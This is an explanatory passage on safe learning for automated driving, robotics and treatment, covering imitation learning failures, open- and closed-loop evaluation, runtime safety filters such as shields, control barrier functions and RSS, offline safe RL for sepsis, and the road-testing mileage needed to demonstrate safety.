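The total cost cannot exceed T, because no step costs more than 1. At 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes of driving, the limit equals this maximum, so it guarantees nothing. At 10,000 steps it is ten times the maximum. But a car that never recovered from a mistake would still lose more than a third of a 1,000-step drive on average, even with a score of 99.9% on the logs.

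Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to fill the gap in the records:

1. Train a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, the extra cost of the best policy is at most about uεT. The error rate ε is measured in the situations that the policies themselves produce, and may be higher than the error rate on the expert's logs. The new term u is the most that one error could add to the total cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If an expert could always undo a drift within five steps, u would be at most 5, and the limit for 1,000 steps would be 5 instead of 1,000.

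If an error is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes DAgger's guarantee no better than the one for plain copying. The proof is therefore useful for errors a car can correct, such as drifting out of a lane, but not for irreversible ones, such as hitting a pedestrian.

DAgger also needs more than records, because an unfinished policy has to act in step 2. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where errors could not hurt anyone. On a real road, the same procedure would be a form of exploration.

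Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), researchers at Waymo, found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough for a program that simply copied recorded driving to handle complex situations. They added artificial disturbances to the recorded paths, so that some examples ended in a collision or off the road, and penalised the program for these outcomes. The resulting policy was robust enough to drive a real car in a demonstration.

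### Braking because the brake light is on

A program trained to copy recorded behaviour can also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program that sees both the road and the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the program drives, the light stays off until the program brakes, so it may never start braking. A program that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake when it sees a pedestrian ahead, so it drives better despite having less information.

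*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the mistake in probabilities. In the logs, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. But if someone switched the light on by hand, drivers would brake no more often than usual, so P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake), where "do" means that someone sets the light instead of observing it. Logs of ordinary driving contain no such experiments.

Holding back some of the logs for testing does not expose the problem, because the light predicts braking just as well in those. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where one program received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical program did not:

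| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The program with history predicted the expert's actions better but had nearly twice as many collisions. A likely reason is that past positions reveal what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it.

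This is a form of confounding, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats it as such. The hazard causes both the braking and the light, just as severe illness caused both treatment and death in the hospital examples. Recording everything the driver saw may not fix this. Even if the pedestrian is clearly visible in the image, the program may rely on the light because it is easier to detect.

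De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that reflects the true causes. Finding it requires information from outside the logs, which they get either by letting the candidate policies drive and comparing their rewards, or by asking an expert about situations in which the candidates disagree. The second method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger did.

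Researchers disagree about what explains these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some attribute them to distribution shift, not to confusion about causes. It lists several versions of the problem, including cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the logs usually did, and robots whose movements depend on a particular camera angle. Repeatedly asking an expert is a general but demanding solution. Otherwise, each version has needed its own solution, and nobody has shown that one of these works for another version. The paper therefore calls the problem a "standing hazard" of imitation learning.

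### Error on logs and success in motion

Researchers call a test on logs "open-loop" because the program's choices do not affect what it sees next. In a "closed-loop" test, the program drives and deals with the consequences. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well open-loop results predict closed-loop results. They trained 45 steering models with different data, network designs and training methods, then compared each model's error on logs with its success in 25 trips through a simulated town it had not seen before.

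Among the better-scoring half of the models, the correlation between the usual measure of error and the success rate was only 0.39 in absolute value, so log error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39² ≈ 0.15). Three models had almost identical errors of 0.0065 or 0.0066 but completed 4%, 36% and 56% of their trips. In another pair with similar errors, one model drove well and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A single large error in a turn can end the trip but hardly changes an average over thousands of frames.

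The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers added test images from cameras that pointed 30 degrees to either side, which resemble the view from a car that has begun to veer off course. When the researchers used logs to pick the best driver from each of 12 groups of models, they were right six times with the usual measure of error and ten times with a measure that counted how often the error was large relative to the correct steering angle.

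These figures come from one simulator and from models that controlled only the steering, so the exact correlations may not apply to current systems, but the general problem remains. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says it is still unclear whether scores on logs reflect driving on real roads, and *Alpamayo-R1* describes the gap between the two kinds of test as well established.

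The experiments strongly support the fourth premise of the argument for guarantees, that a policy learned from records can seem good when it is bad. But developers of driving software can discover that a policy is bad in simulation, which is more realistic for cars than for patients.

### Combining imitation with reinforcement learning

A copier has no direct information about which errors matter. Clipping a parked car and passing it with ten centimetres to spare are almost the same path, so they have similar imitation errors. RL can penalise the collision directly. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two methods at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximised

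expected reward + λ × average log-probability of the human's actions

The reward penalised getting too close to other road users or the edge of the road, and λ set the weight on imitation. Imitation guided the policy where human examples were plentiful, while the reward mainly guided it in unfamiliar situations.

The logs supplied the scenes, but the policy was trained in a simulator, where it controlled one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. This is online RL in a simulation built from logs, not offline RL. The researchers also trained a program to estimate how likely each ten-second scene was to lead to a collision or near miss, and used the most difficult 10% for training. In the table, a failure means a collision or leaving the road.

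| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus RL | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination reduced failures in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with the best imitation method. Across all scenes it did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. It also covered less distance, because the reward did not include progress. RL alone drove unnaturally, with swerves and abrupt acceleration, and covered only 71% of the distance. In a separate test, adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without greatly increasing failures.

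The simulator exaggerated some of the failures. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined method, and 15 were collisions in which another road user followed its recorded path into the car. A real driver might have braked. Replaying recorded paths could also hide failures, since a real driver might react badly to an unexpected manoeuvre.

### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

Most recent driving models also start with imitation and improve on it afterwards. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call this second stage post-training. Besides RL, it includes copying a stronger "teacher" program, learning from comparisons between better and worse paths, and choosing among several proposed paths while driving. They list limited evaluation on real vehicles as one of the field's main difficulties.

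RL at this stage often uses logs without a simulator. The model proposes several paths for a recorded moment, and a program scores each path against the recorded positions of nearby vehicles and people. Simple geometry can show whether an untried path would have hit a parked car, though for moving traffic the calculation assumes that nobody would have reacted to the new path. Hospital records allow no comparable calculation of whether a different dose would have saved a patient.

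*Alpamayo-R1* uses this approach for a model that writes a short explanation of the scene before it chooses a path. Its RL stage rewarded good explanations, agreement between the explanation and the path, and safe, smooth movement. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 6.9% to 3.7%, mostly because of the safety reward. Rewarding only the explanations raised their quality score from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the chosen paths then agreed with them less often than before.

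The fall in close encounters was measured on logged scenes, a kind of test that was a poor predictor of driving performance in Codevilla and colleagues' study. The paper also reports closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes from camera recordings. In these tests, the share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, but this improvement came from training on explanations, before any RL. The tests covered only 75 difficult scenes and excluded incidents in which the car had moved more than four metres from its recorded path, because the reconstructed images become unreliable there. This exclusion may have removed some of the worst failures.

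*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) provides closed-loop evidence for RL itself. In AlpaSim, RL reduced the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 24% to 12%. The average distance between incidents that were the car's fault rose from 270 to 370 metres, which is a substantial improvement, but such incidents were still frequent in these simulated scenes. The paper describes the new behaviour as safer but more conservative, which resembles the loss of progress in Waymo's study.

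Other developers run RL inside the simulator but limit how much it can change the original policy. *AXE* (2026) kept all 48 million parameters of an imitation policy fixed and trained about half a million new ones in 1,761 reconstructed scenes, with a penalty for departing from the original policy. The policy chooses from 8,192 paths taken from recorded driving, so it cannot make a tight U-turn. A safety filter removes unsafe paths, but it can miss the danger from a vehicle that the system fails to detect. *CLEAR* (2026) uses RL to learn corrections to the path and speed that an imitation model proposes. These designs resemble pessimism in offline RL, but they have no proven limit on harm.

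These systems still use DAgger, usually with a program in place of the human expert. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving software openpilot, the policy drives in AlpaSim and the situations it reaches are added to the training data. A teacher program with access to a map supplies some of the corrections. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) has an expert program monitor the policy and take over in certain situations, such as an impending collision. The policy then trains on the expert's actions and on the moments just before each takeover. *DriveZero* (2026) first trains a teacher with RL in simplified worlds built from logs, then trains a camera-based policy to copy the teacher's paths.

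The third premise, that RL should learn from existing records, is only partly right for cars. Logs provide the starting policy and the scenes, but most of these systems improve by trying actions that are not in the logs, in settings where a crash harms nobody, much as in self-play simulation.

### Robots that practise

Robot developers can often let a machine practise in the real world, because a failed attempt may only spill coffee or crease a shirt. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a system from the company Physical Intelligence that combines offline RL with such practice. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and controls two robot arms. The team first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of a particular task. After that, they repeated three steps:

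1. The robot attempts the task while people record whether it succeeds. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. It uses this to label each recorded action as better or worse than a set standard.
3. The policy trains on all the actions together with their labels. When the robot next attempts the task, the team asks it for actions of the better kind.

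The second network learns only from the outcomes of recorded actions, so it avoids the overestimation that made early offline algorithms fail. In theory, a policy that follows the labels should improve on the one that produced the data, but this requires correct labels, and a network can only estimate them.

Practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Two other RL methods, using the same data on an easier laundry task, did little to improve on the policy the robot had before practice.

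When robots assembled cardboard boxes, the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original figure after the second. Each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an operator ready to intervene. A temporary decline is acceptable when the result is fewer boxes, but in a hospital or on a road, someone would have to show beforehand that the first update was safe.

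Amin and colleagues used human corrections mainly to prevent catastrophic failures and show the robot how to recover from mistakes. They found that corrections alone were not enough, because the task is disrupted when an operator takes over, the quality of corrections varies, and operators cannot improve subtle qualities such as speed. People also had to judge the results and reset the scene after attempts.

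Practice is harder when a mistake can damage the machine. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) studies a robot hand with 16 independent joint movements, where each mistake takes up robot time and may require someone to attend to the hardware. A human therefore takes over before a failure becomes unrecoverable. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) tries to reduce the need for human help by training a model to predict failures and a separate policy to recover from them.

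Human help can make a policy look better than it is. Suppose a robot completes 95 of 100 attempts, but an operator helps with 30 of those 95. Its unaided success rate is 65%. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if the robot completes it without help, and notes that earlier work did not make this distinction. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends reporting human interventions and safety incidents alongside success rates.

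Software is starting to take over some of the supervision. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a program that monitors the estimated value of the robot's situation and starts a recovery routine when the value keeps falling. On five tasks with a real robot arm, the program needed 57% fewer human interventions than a leading method that relies on an operator, and average success rose by 8.6%.

This kind of supervision suits a robot arm better than a car. An arm can usually stop where it is, and an operator has time to think. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in the second it might take a supervisor to react, and stopping suddenly can cause a crash. Even for arms, *UniIntervene++* (2026), a later version that continues to learn while the robot practises, backs up the learned supervisor with a human override outside the learning system.

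## Safety limits enforced while the system runs

### A proved program around an unproved policy

A car needs an override that acts faster than a human supervisor, so engineers build it in software. They prove that a much simpler program around the learned policy will step in before the policy can cause harm, rather than trying to prove that the policy itself is safe.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a common version, the simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which could be a learned policy, normally drives the car. A baseline controller follows one fixed strategy, such as braking, and engineers have proved that this strategy avoids a collision if it starts while a certain condition holds. A decision module keeps checking the condition. It gives control to the baseline controller when the condition fails, and returns control to the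 advanced controller when the condition holds again with a margin.

The proof covers every action the advanced controller might choose, so developers can retrain the policy without repeating the proof. It also does not depend on how well the training data covered the road. It does require a correct model of how the car and its surroundings can move, and most objections to this approach concern that model.

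### Limits on average cost

A more common way to make RL safer is to train the policy under a limit on harm. A constrained MDP gives each action a cost as well as a reward, and the learner has to solve

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the highest average total cost allowed. Many algorithms subtract λ times the cost from the reward, and raise λ for as long as the average cost exceeds d.

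An average limit permits rare severe harm, as in the earlier example of over-anticoagulated patients. If a car may spend an average of 0.1 seconds per trip outside its lane, a policy can meet the limit by driving perfectly on 999 trips and spending 100 seconds in the oncoming lane on the thousandth. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses lane-keeping as an example of a constraint that could lead to catastrophe if a car satisfied it only on average.

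*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends limiting quantities such as energy use over the whole trip, and setting limits at every step to prevent accidents. But the chance of a crash allowed at each step has to be extremely small. If the limit allows a one in 100,000 chance at each step, a ten-minute drive with 6,000 steps can have a 6% chance of a crash.

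Sootla and colleagues instead add the remaining safety budget to the state. Suppose an insulin system may allow a patient at most 30 minutes of low glucose a day. A policy based only on the patient's present condition picks the same dose whether the patient has had 29 minutes of low glucose that day or none. If the state includes the remaining budget, the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. In theory, an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget makes the limit hold with probability one, but the researchers have to use a large finite penalty, so the learned policy only approximates this guarantee.

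Setting d to zero would forbid all harm, but guaranteeing that a harm will never occur requires a model of what can happen, not just data.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield from such a model and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Their example is a 100-litre hot water tank, for which an RL program learns to save energy by opening and closing the inlet valve. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The main part of the rule is

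G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

where G means "at all times" and ∧ means "and". In words, the tank must never run dry or overflow.

An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the controller chooses the valve position and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst flows the model permits. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can keep to the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows only actions that lead to such states.

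The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, it would have to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, filling the tank. A checker that checked only one second ahead would let the valve open and then be unable to close it in time.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can replace the learner's chosen action when that action is unsafe. If the shield replaces unsafe actions throughout training, the learner has no need to avoid them, and the final policy may still choose them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

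Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield enforces the rule and blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Both proofs assume that the model is right. If a leak made the tank lose 3 litres a second, it could run dry even with the shield working as designed.

The shield's size depends on the rule and the simplified model, not on everything the learner observes. The game for the tank has only 602 states. Traffic is harder to reduce to a short list of states because positions and speeds vary continuously.

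### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function applies the same idea to continuous motion. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, review the theory. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The controller must then always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the chosen action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality allows h to fall quickly when it is large but not to fall at all when it reaches zero, so the system cannot leave the safe set. Ames and colleagues give a theorem that a controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the system safe for as long as it runs, under some technical conditions.

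Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stopped lorry 20 metres ahead, and can count on braking at 4 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop. Let h be the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance, which is 7.5 metres, and let α(h) be h/2. If the car accelerates at a, then h changes at −10 − 2.5a metres per second. The inequality becomes

−10 − 2.5a ≥ −3.75, so a ≤ −2.5

If the learned policy would keep the car's speed constant, the filter makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s², the smallest change that satisfies the inequality. At 40 metres from the lorry, the same calculation would let the car accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s². If h fell to zero, the car would have to brake at the full 4 m/s².

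The inequality here is linear in the action, so the smallest change is easy to find. Choosing h is harder. If h were just the distance to the lorry, the filter would not account for the car's speed and could require more braking than the car can produce.

Real cars also differ from the equations. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system subject to disturbances stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. In the example, the enlarged set would include some collisions, so the designer would have to require a few metres of extra space. The designer must know how large the disturbances can get to decide how many metres to add.

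### A minimum following distance

The best-known safety rules for automated driving are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, provided that other road users stay within stated limits. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it.

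It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

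or zero if the result is negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes at a_max. The rear car accelerates at a_accel for its response time ρ, then brakes at a_min, the least braking it promises to apply.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, covering 10.4 metres and reaching 21.5 m/s. It then brakes at its minimum rate of 4 m/s² and needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop. The front car brakes at its maximum rate of 8 m/s² and needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, compared with 40 metres under the two-second rule.

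If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within half a second, at 4 m/s² or more, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction. While the gap is safe, the cars have not collided. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the formula leaves enough room for the required braking, so the rear car either regains a safe gap or stops without contact. The same argument applies from that moment on. With several cars nearby, the system calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest.

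*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the following-distance part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about physical motion, and carried the proof over to working code. This leaves little room for a mistake in the algebra or the programming. It does not help with the choice of braking figures, which makes a large difference:

| Rear car's minimum braking (m/s²) | Front car's maximum braking (m/s²) | Minimum distance (m) |
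|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 35 |
| 4 | 8 | 43 |
| 4 | 10 | 48 |
| 4 | No limit | 68 |
| 6 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 8 | 101 |

If the front car's braking has no limit, the formula treats that car as stationary. The last row could describe a car that has lost half its braking on snow and is following a car with much better tyres.

A wrong figure can invalidate the guarantee. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² but the 43-metre gap was calculated for only 8 m/s², the gap is 5 metres too short. In the worst case, the rear car would hit the front one at about 6 m/s (23 km/h).

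Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, also found that the formula can miss a collision while both cars are still moving, because it compares only where they would come to rest. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop first. But the rear car would gain 2.4 metres on the front car before its speed fell below the front car's, so a gap of 2 metres would end in a crash. The theorem was correct, because the original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but an engineer couldn't tell from the formula alone that it excludes this case. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover it.

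### Errors in perception and surprises from other drivers

The following-distance rule assumes that the car has detected the vehicle in front. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the perception system misses that vehicle, nobody can guarantee that the car will obey the rule.

Mobileye proposes using at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system misses a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which is the fatality rate that Mobileye's paper sets as its goal. Developers could measure each system's error rate with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, far less than they would need to observe the combined failure directly.

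The calculation depends heavily on the two systems failing independently, but bad weather can affect cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) at the same time. If 1% of one system's failures coincided with failures of the other, both would fail together about once in three million hours, 300 times as often as the goal. Redundancy is still a large improvement, but evidence that each system works well alone does not establish how often both will fail together.

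Koopman and colleagues note that the car's own braking is uncertain too, because of worn or wet brakes, poor tyres, downhill slopes and bends, where turning uses up some of the grip that braking needs. The car also can't measure how well the vehicle ahead can brake, since that vehicle's owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. The researchers propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as a dry, flat road, and proving a safe distance for each. The car could still misidentify its category, but developers can study that risk statistically.

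Other people may also break the assumptions, for example by reversing suddenly on a motorway. The RSS paper argues that human drivers must also make reasonable assumptions, and that a car prepared for every possible behaviour would have to stay parked. That is a good reason to make assumptions, but RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a crash, and a passenger can still die in a crash that is not the car's fault. The paper proposes that regulators help choose the figures, so that society decides which behaviour a car must allow for.

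### The cost of caution

Large safety margins make a car less useful. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into a 101-metre gap, and the car would have to brake each time to restore it. Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing automated cars, describes RSS distances as intentionally conservative. To judge whether a crash was avoidable, it uses shorter distances based on the limits of physics.

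One response is to adjust the margin to the conditions. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and produces text. Every two seconds, the model classifies the front camera's view by road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. The system converts these labels into estimates of grip and visibility, which set limits on speed, steering and following distance. A conventional controller chooses actions within those limits 20 times a second, so it never has to wait for the slower model.

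In the CARLA driving simulator, this system completed every trial across a range of weather and road conditions. It outperformed both a conventional controller and another system based on a vision-language model. Adapting to grip and adapting to visibility each contributed to the improvement. This is evidence that a car can be less cautious on dry roads without being reckless on snow. But the safety guarantee now depends on a neural network's label. The network can label the road surface only as dry, wet or snow, all of which appeared in the simulator. If it labelled black ice as "wet", the controller would correctly enforce limits that were too loose.

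Another objection is that an override might stop a policy from learning well. Earlier studies had found that a policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, and the repeated corrections make the system's movements jerky and inefficient. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this loss of performance is avoidable. They define a perfect filter as one that replaces every action that could lead out of the largest possible safe set, and no others.

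The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, so to the learner, an unsafe action has the effect of a safe one. The filtered problem is still an MDP, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. The best policy it can find, used with the same filter, has the same value as the best policy that never breaks the rule. All training is also safe, as long as each episode starts in the safe set.

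In simulated robot tasks from the standard benchmark Safety Gymnasium, the filtered learners broke no safety rules during training and ended up performing as well as or better than learners without a filter. Developers should therefore train a policy with the same filter it will have when deployed. The theorem does not cover filters that are stricter than necessary, as most practical filters are. For example, a filter for the water tank that blocked the valve above 50 litres would be safe, but it could rule out the most efficient way to run the heater.

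Neither of these recent tests used a real car. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that RSS was already running in Mobileye's test fleet, but its use there does not show how many crashes it prevents.

### Hard limits on insulin

Safety limits on insulin pumps are the closest medical counterpart to a braking rule. Many pumps receive a glucose reading every few minutes and pause delivery when glucose is low or predicted to become low soon. Pumps also have a maximum dose. Both limits apply whether the dose comes from a person, a formula or a learned policy.

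Looking ahead matters here, as with the water tank, because insulin keeps lowering glucose for several hours and a pump cannot remove what it has delivered. Suppose a patient's glucose is 8 mmol/L, each unit of insulin eventually lowers it by 2 mmol/L, and one unit from an earlier dose has yet to act. To keep glucose at 4.5 mmol/L or above, a filter could allow at most (8 − 4.5)/2 − 1 = 0.75 more units.

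This limit depends on the patient's response to insulin, much as the following distance depends on braking. If exercise has made the patient more sensitive, so that each unit lowers glucose by 3 mmol/L, the 1.75 units would bring it down to 2.75 mmol/L, which is dangerously low. The patient would then need sugar, because pausing the pump would not be enough. Unlike a stationary car, which can usually stay where it is, a pump cannot stay paused indefinitely, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become seriously ill within hours.

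Even so, low glucose is unusually well suited to a safety limit because a sensor measures it directly, doctors roughly agree on where danger begins, and pausing insulin is safe for long enough to be useful.

### When no treatment is clearly safe

Sepsis treatment has no safe default comparable to braking a car, because withholding a vasopressor can kill a patient and so can giving too much. A dose cap would prevent gross overdoses, but it would not protect a patient who needed more than the policy gave.

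Harm is also hard to define in terms of single decisions. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, argue that safety in RL usually has to be judged over a sequence of steps. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle is allowed to spend up to 20 time steps in hazardous zones, so one step in a zone does not break the rule by itself. The harm from low blood pressure similarly depends on how low it falls and for how long. A shield can handle this by tracking the time, if doctors can agree on a limit.

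The lack of firm bounds on patients' responses is a deeper difficulty. Oh and colleagues count an action as safe only if every possible next state is safe. If almost any response to a drug is possible, however unlikely, there may be no action that passes this test. Guarantees for treatment therefore usually have to limit the probability of harm.

### Keeping a treatment policy within the records

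Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, take such a probabilistic approach to sepsis. Their method, OGSRL, works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier, called the guardian, to recognise combinations of patient state and treatment that the records support well.
2. Learn a model of how patients respond to treatment.
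3. Find the policy with the highest value in that model, subject to limits on how often it leaves the supported region and on medical costs such as low blood oxygen.

Pessimistic algorithms such as CQL discourage unfamiliar treatments, and OGSRL also discourages familiar treatments that would lead to unfamiliar states. Unlike a shield, its guardian works only during training, so nothing checks or replaces a treatment when the policy is in use. Yan and colleagues consider such real-time corrections infeasible in medicine.

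Under the first theorem, the region the guardian accepts will very probably lie inside the region the data truly support, given enough records. A policy that meets the limits will therefore stay in the supported region for a chosen number of decisions with probability at least 1 − δ − β, where δ is the accepted chance that the classifier is wrong and β is the accepted chance that the policy strays. Under a further theorem, if the designer tightens the medical limits enough to allow for errors in the model, the policy will very probably meet the true limits and come close to the best policy available within them.

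These results do not show that the supported region is medically safe. The guardian would accept a treatment that clinicians had often given, even if its apparent benefit came from a hidden cause. The medical limits also apply to averages, as in any constrained MDP, so they permit rare severe harm.

The theorem on model error also needs an enormous amount of data. One part of the error grows with h, the width over which the model averages similar patients, and another grows as 1/√(N hᵏ), where N is the number of records and k is twice the number of patient measurements plus the number of treatments. With 13 measurements and two treatments, k is 28. Even under the most favourable assumption about how smoothly patients' responses vary, halving the error would take about a billion (2³⁰) times as many records. The proof shows that the method works in the limit, but it does not provide an error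 bound that a hospital could use.

Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on 18,923 intensive-care stays, using simpler classifiers than the one in the proof. Adding the guardian raised the model-based algorithm's agreement with clinicians from almost none of its decisions to 55%. It also kept the simulated patients' states close to the recorded ones, whereas without it they drifted into states unlike any in the records.

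The paper also estimates that its policy would reduce mortality by 78%, from 6.32% under standard care to 1.38%. No patient received the treatment. The researchers estimated mortality by simulating patients in a model learned from records, and they used the same type of model to train the policy. A policy can exploit errors in such a model, and a similar model greatly overestimated a learned policy's value in Gottesman and colleagues' work on sepsis. The 6.32% is also far below the 21% mortality in that study, perhaps because the simulation counts only deaths within a short period. The records came from a single hospital system and used four-hour windows, so the timing errors described earlier may affect both the policy and its estimated mortality.

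The medical limits in this test were a minimum blood oxygen saturation of 92% and a minimum urine output of 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. In simulation, the policy reduced readings below the oxygen limit by 50% and readings below the urine limit by 20% compared with standard care, but many patients still fell below both limits.

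## Road testing, safety cases and what regulators accept

### How many miles it takes

A runtime filter protects people only from the dangers in its model, so developers also have to test the whole car. The claim that such testing is too slow to catch a bad policy rests largely on one calculation. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human-driven cars do. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

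Let F be the death rate per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−nF) because F is so small. For 95% confidence, a fleet with the benchmark rate must have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−nF) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to complete a test of roughly 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would usually fail, since it would average three deaths over that distance. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

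Less severe events are more common, so they take fewer miles to measure. The table gives the distances for three American benchmarks, with each rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
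| The fleet's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the benchmark, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

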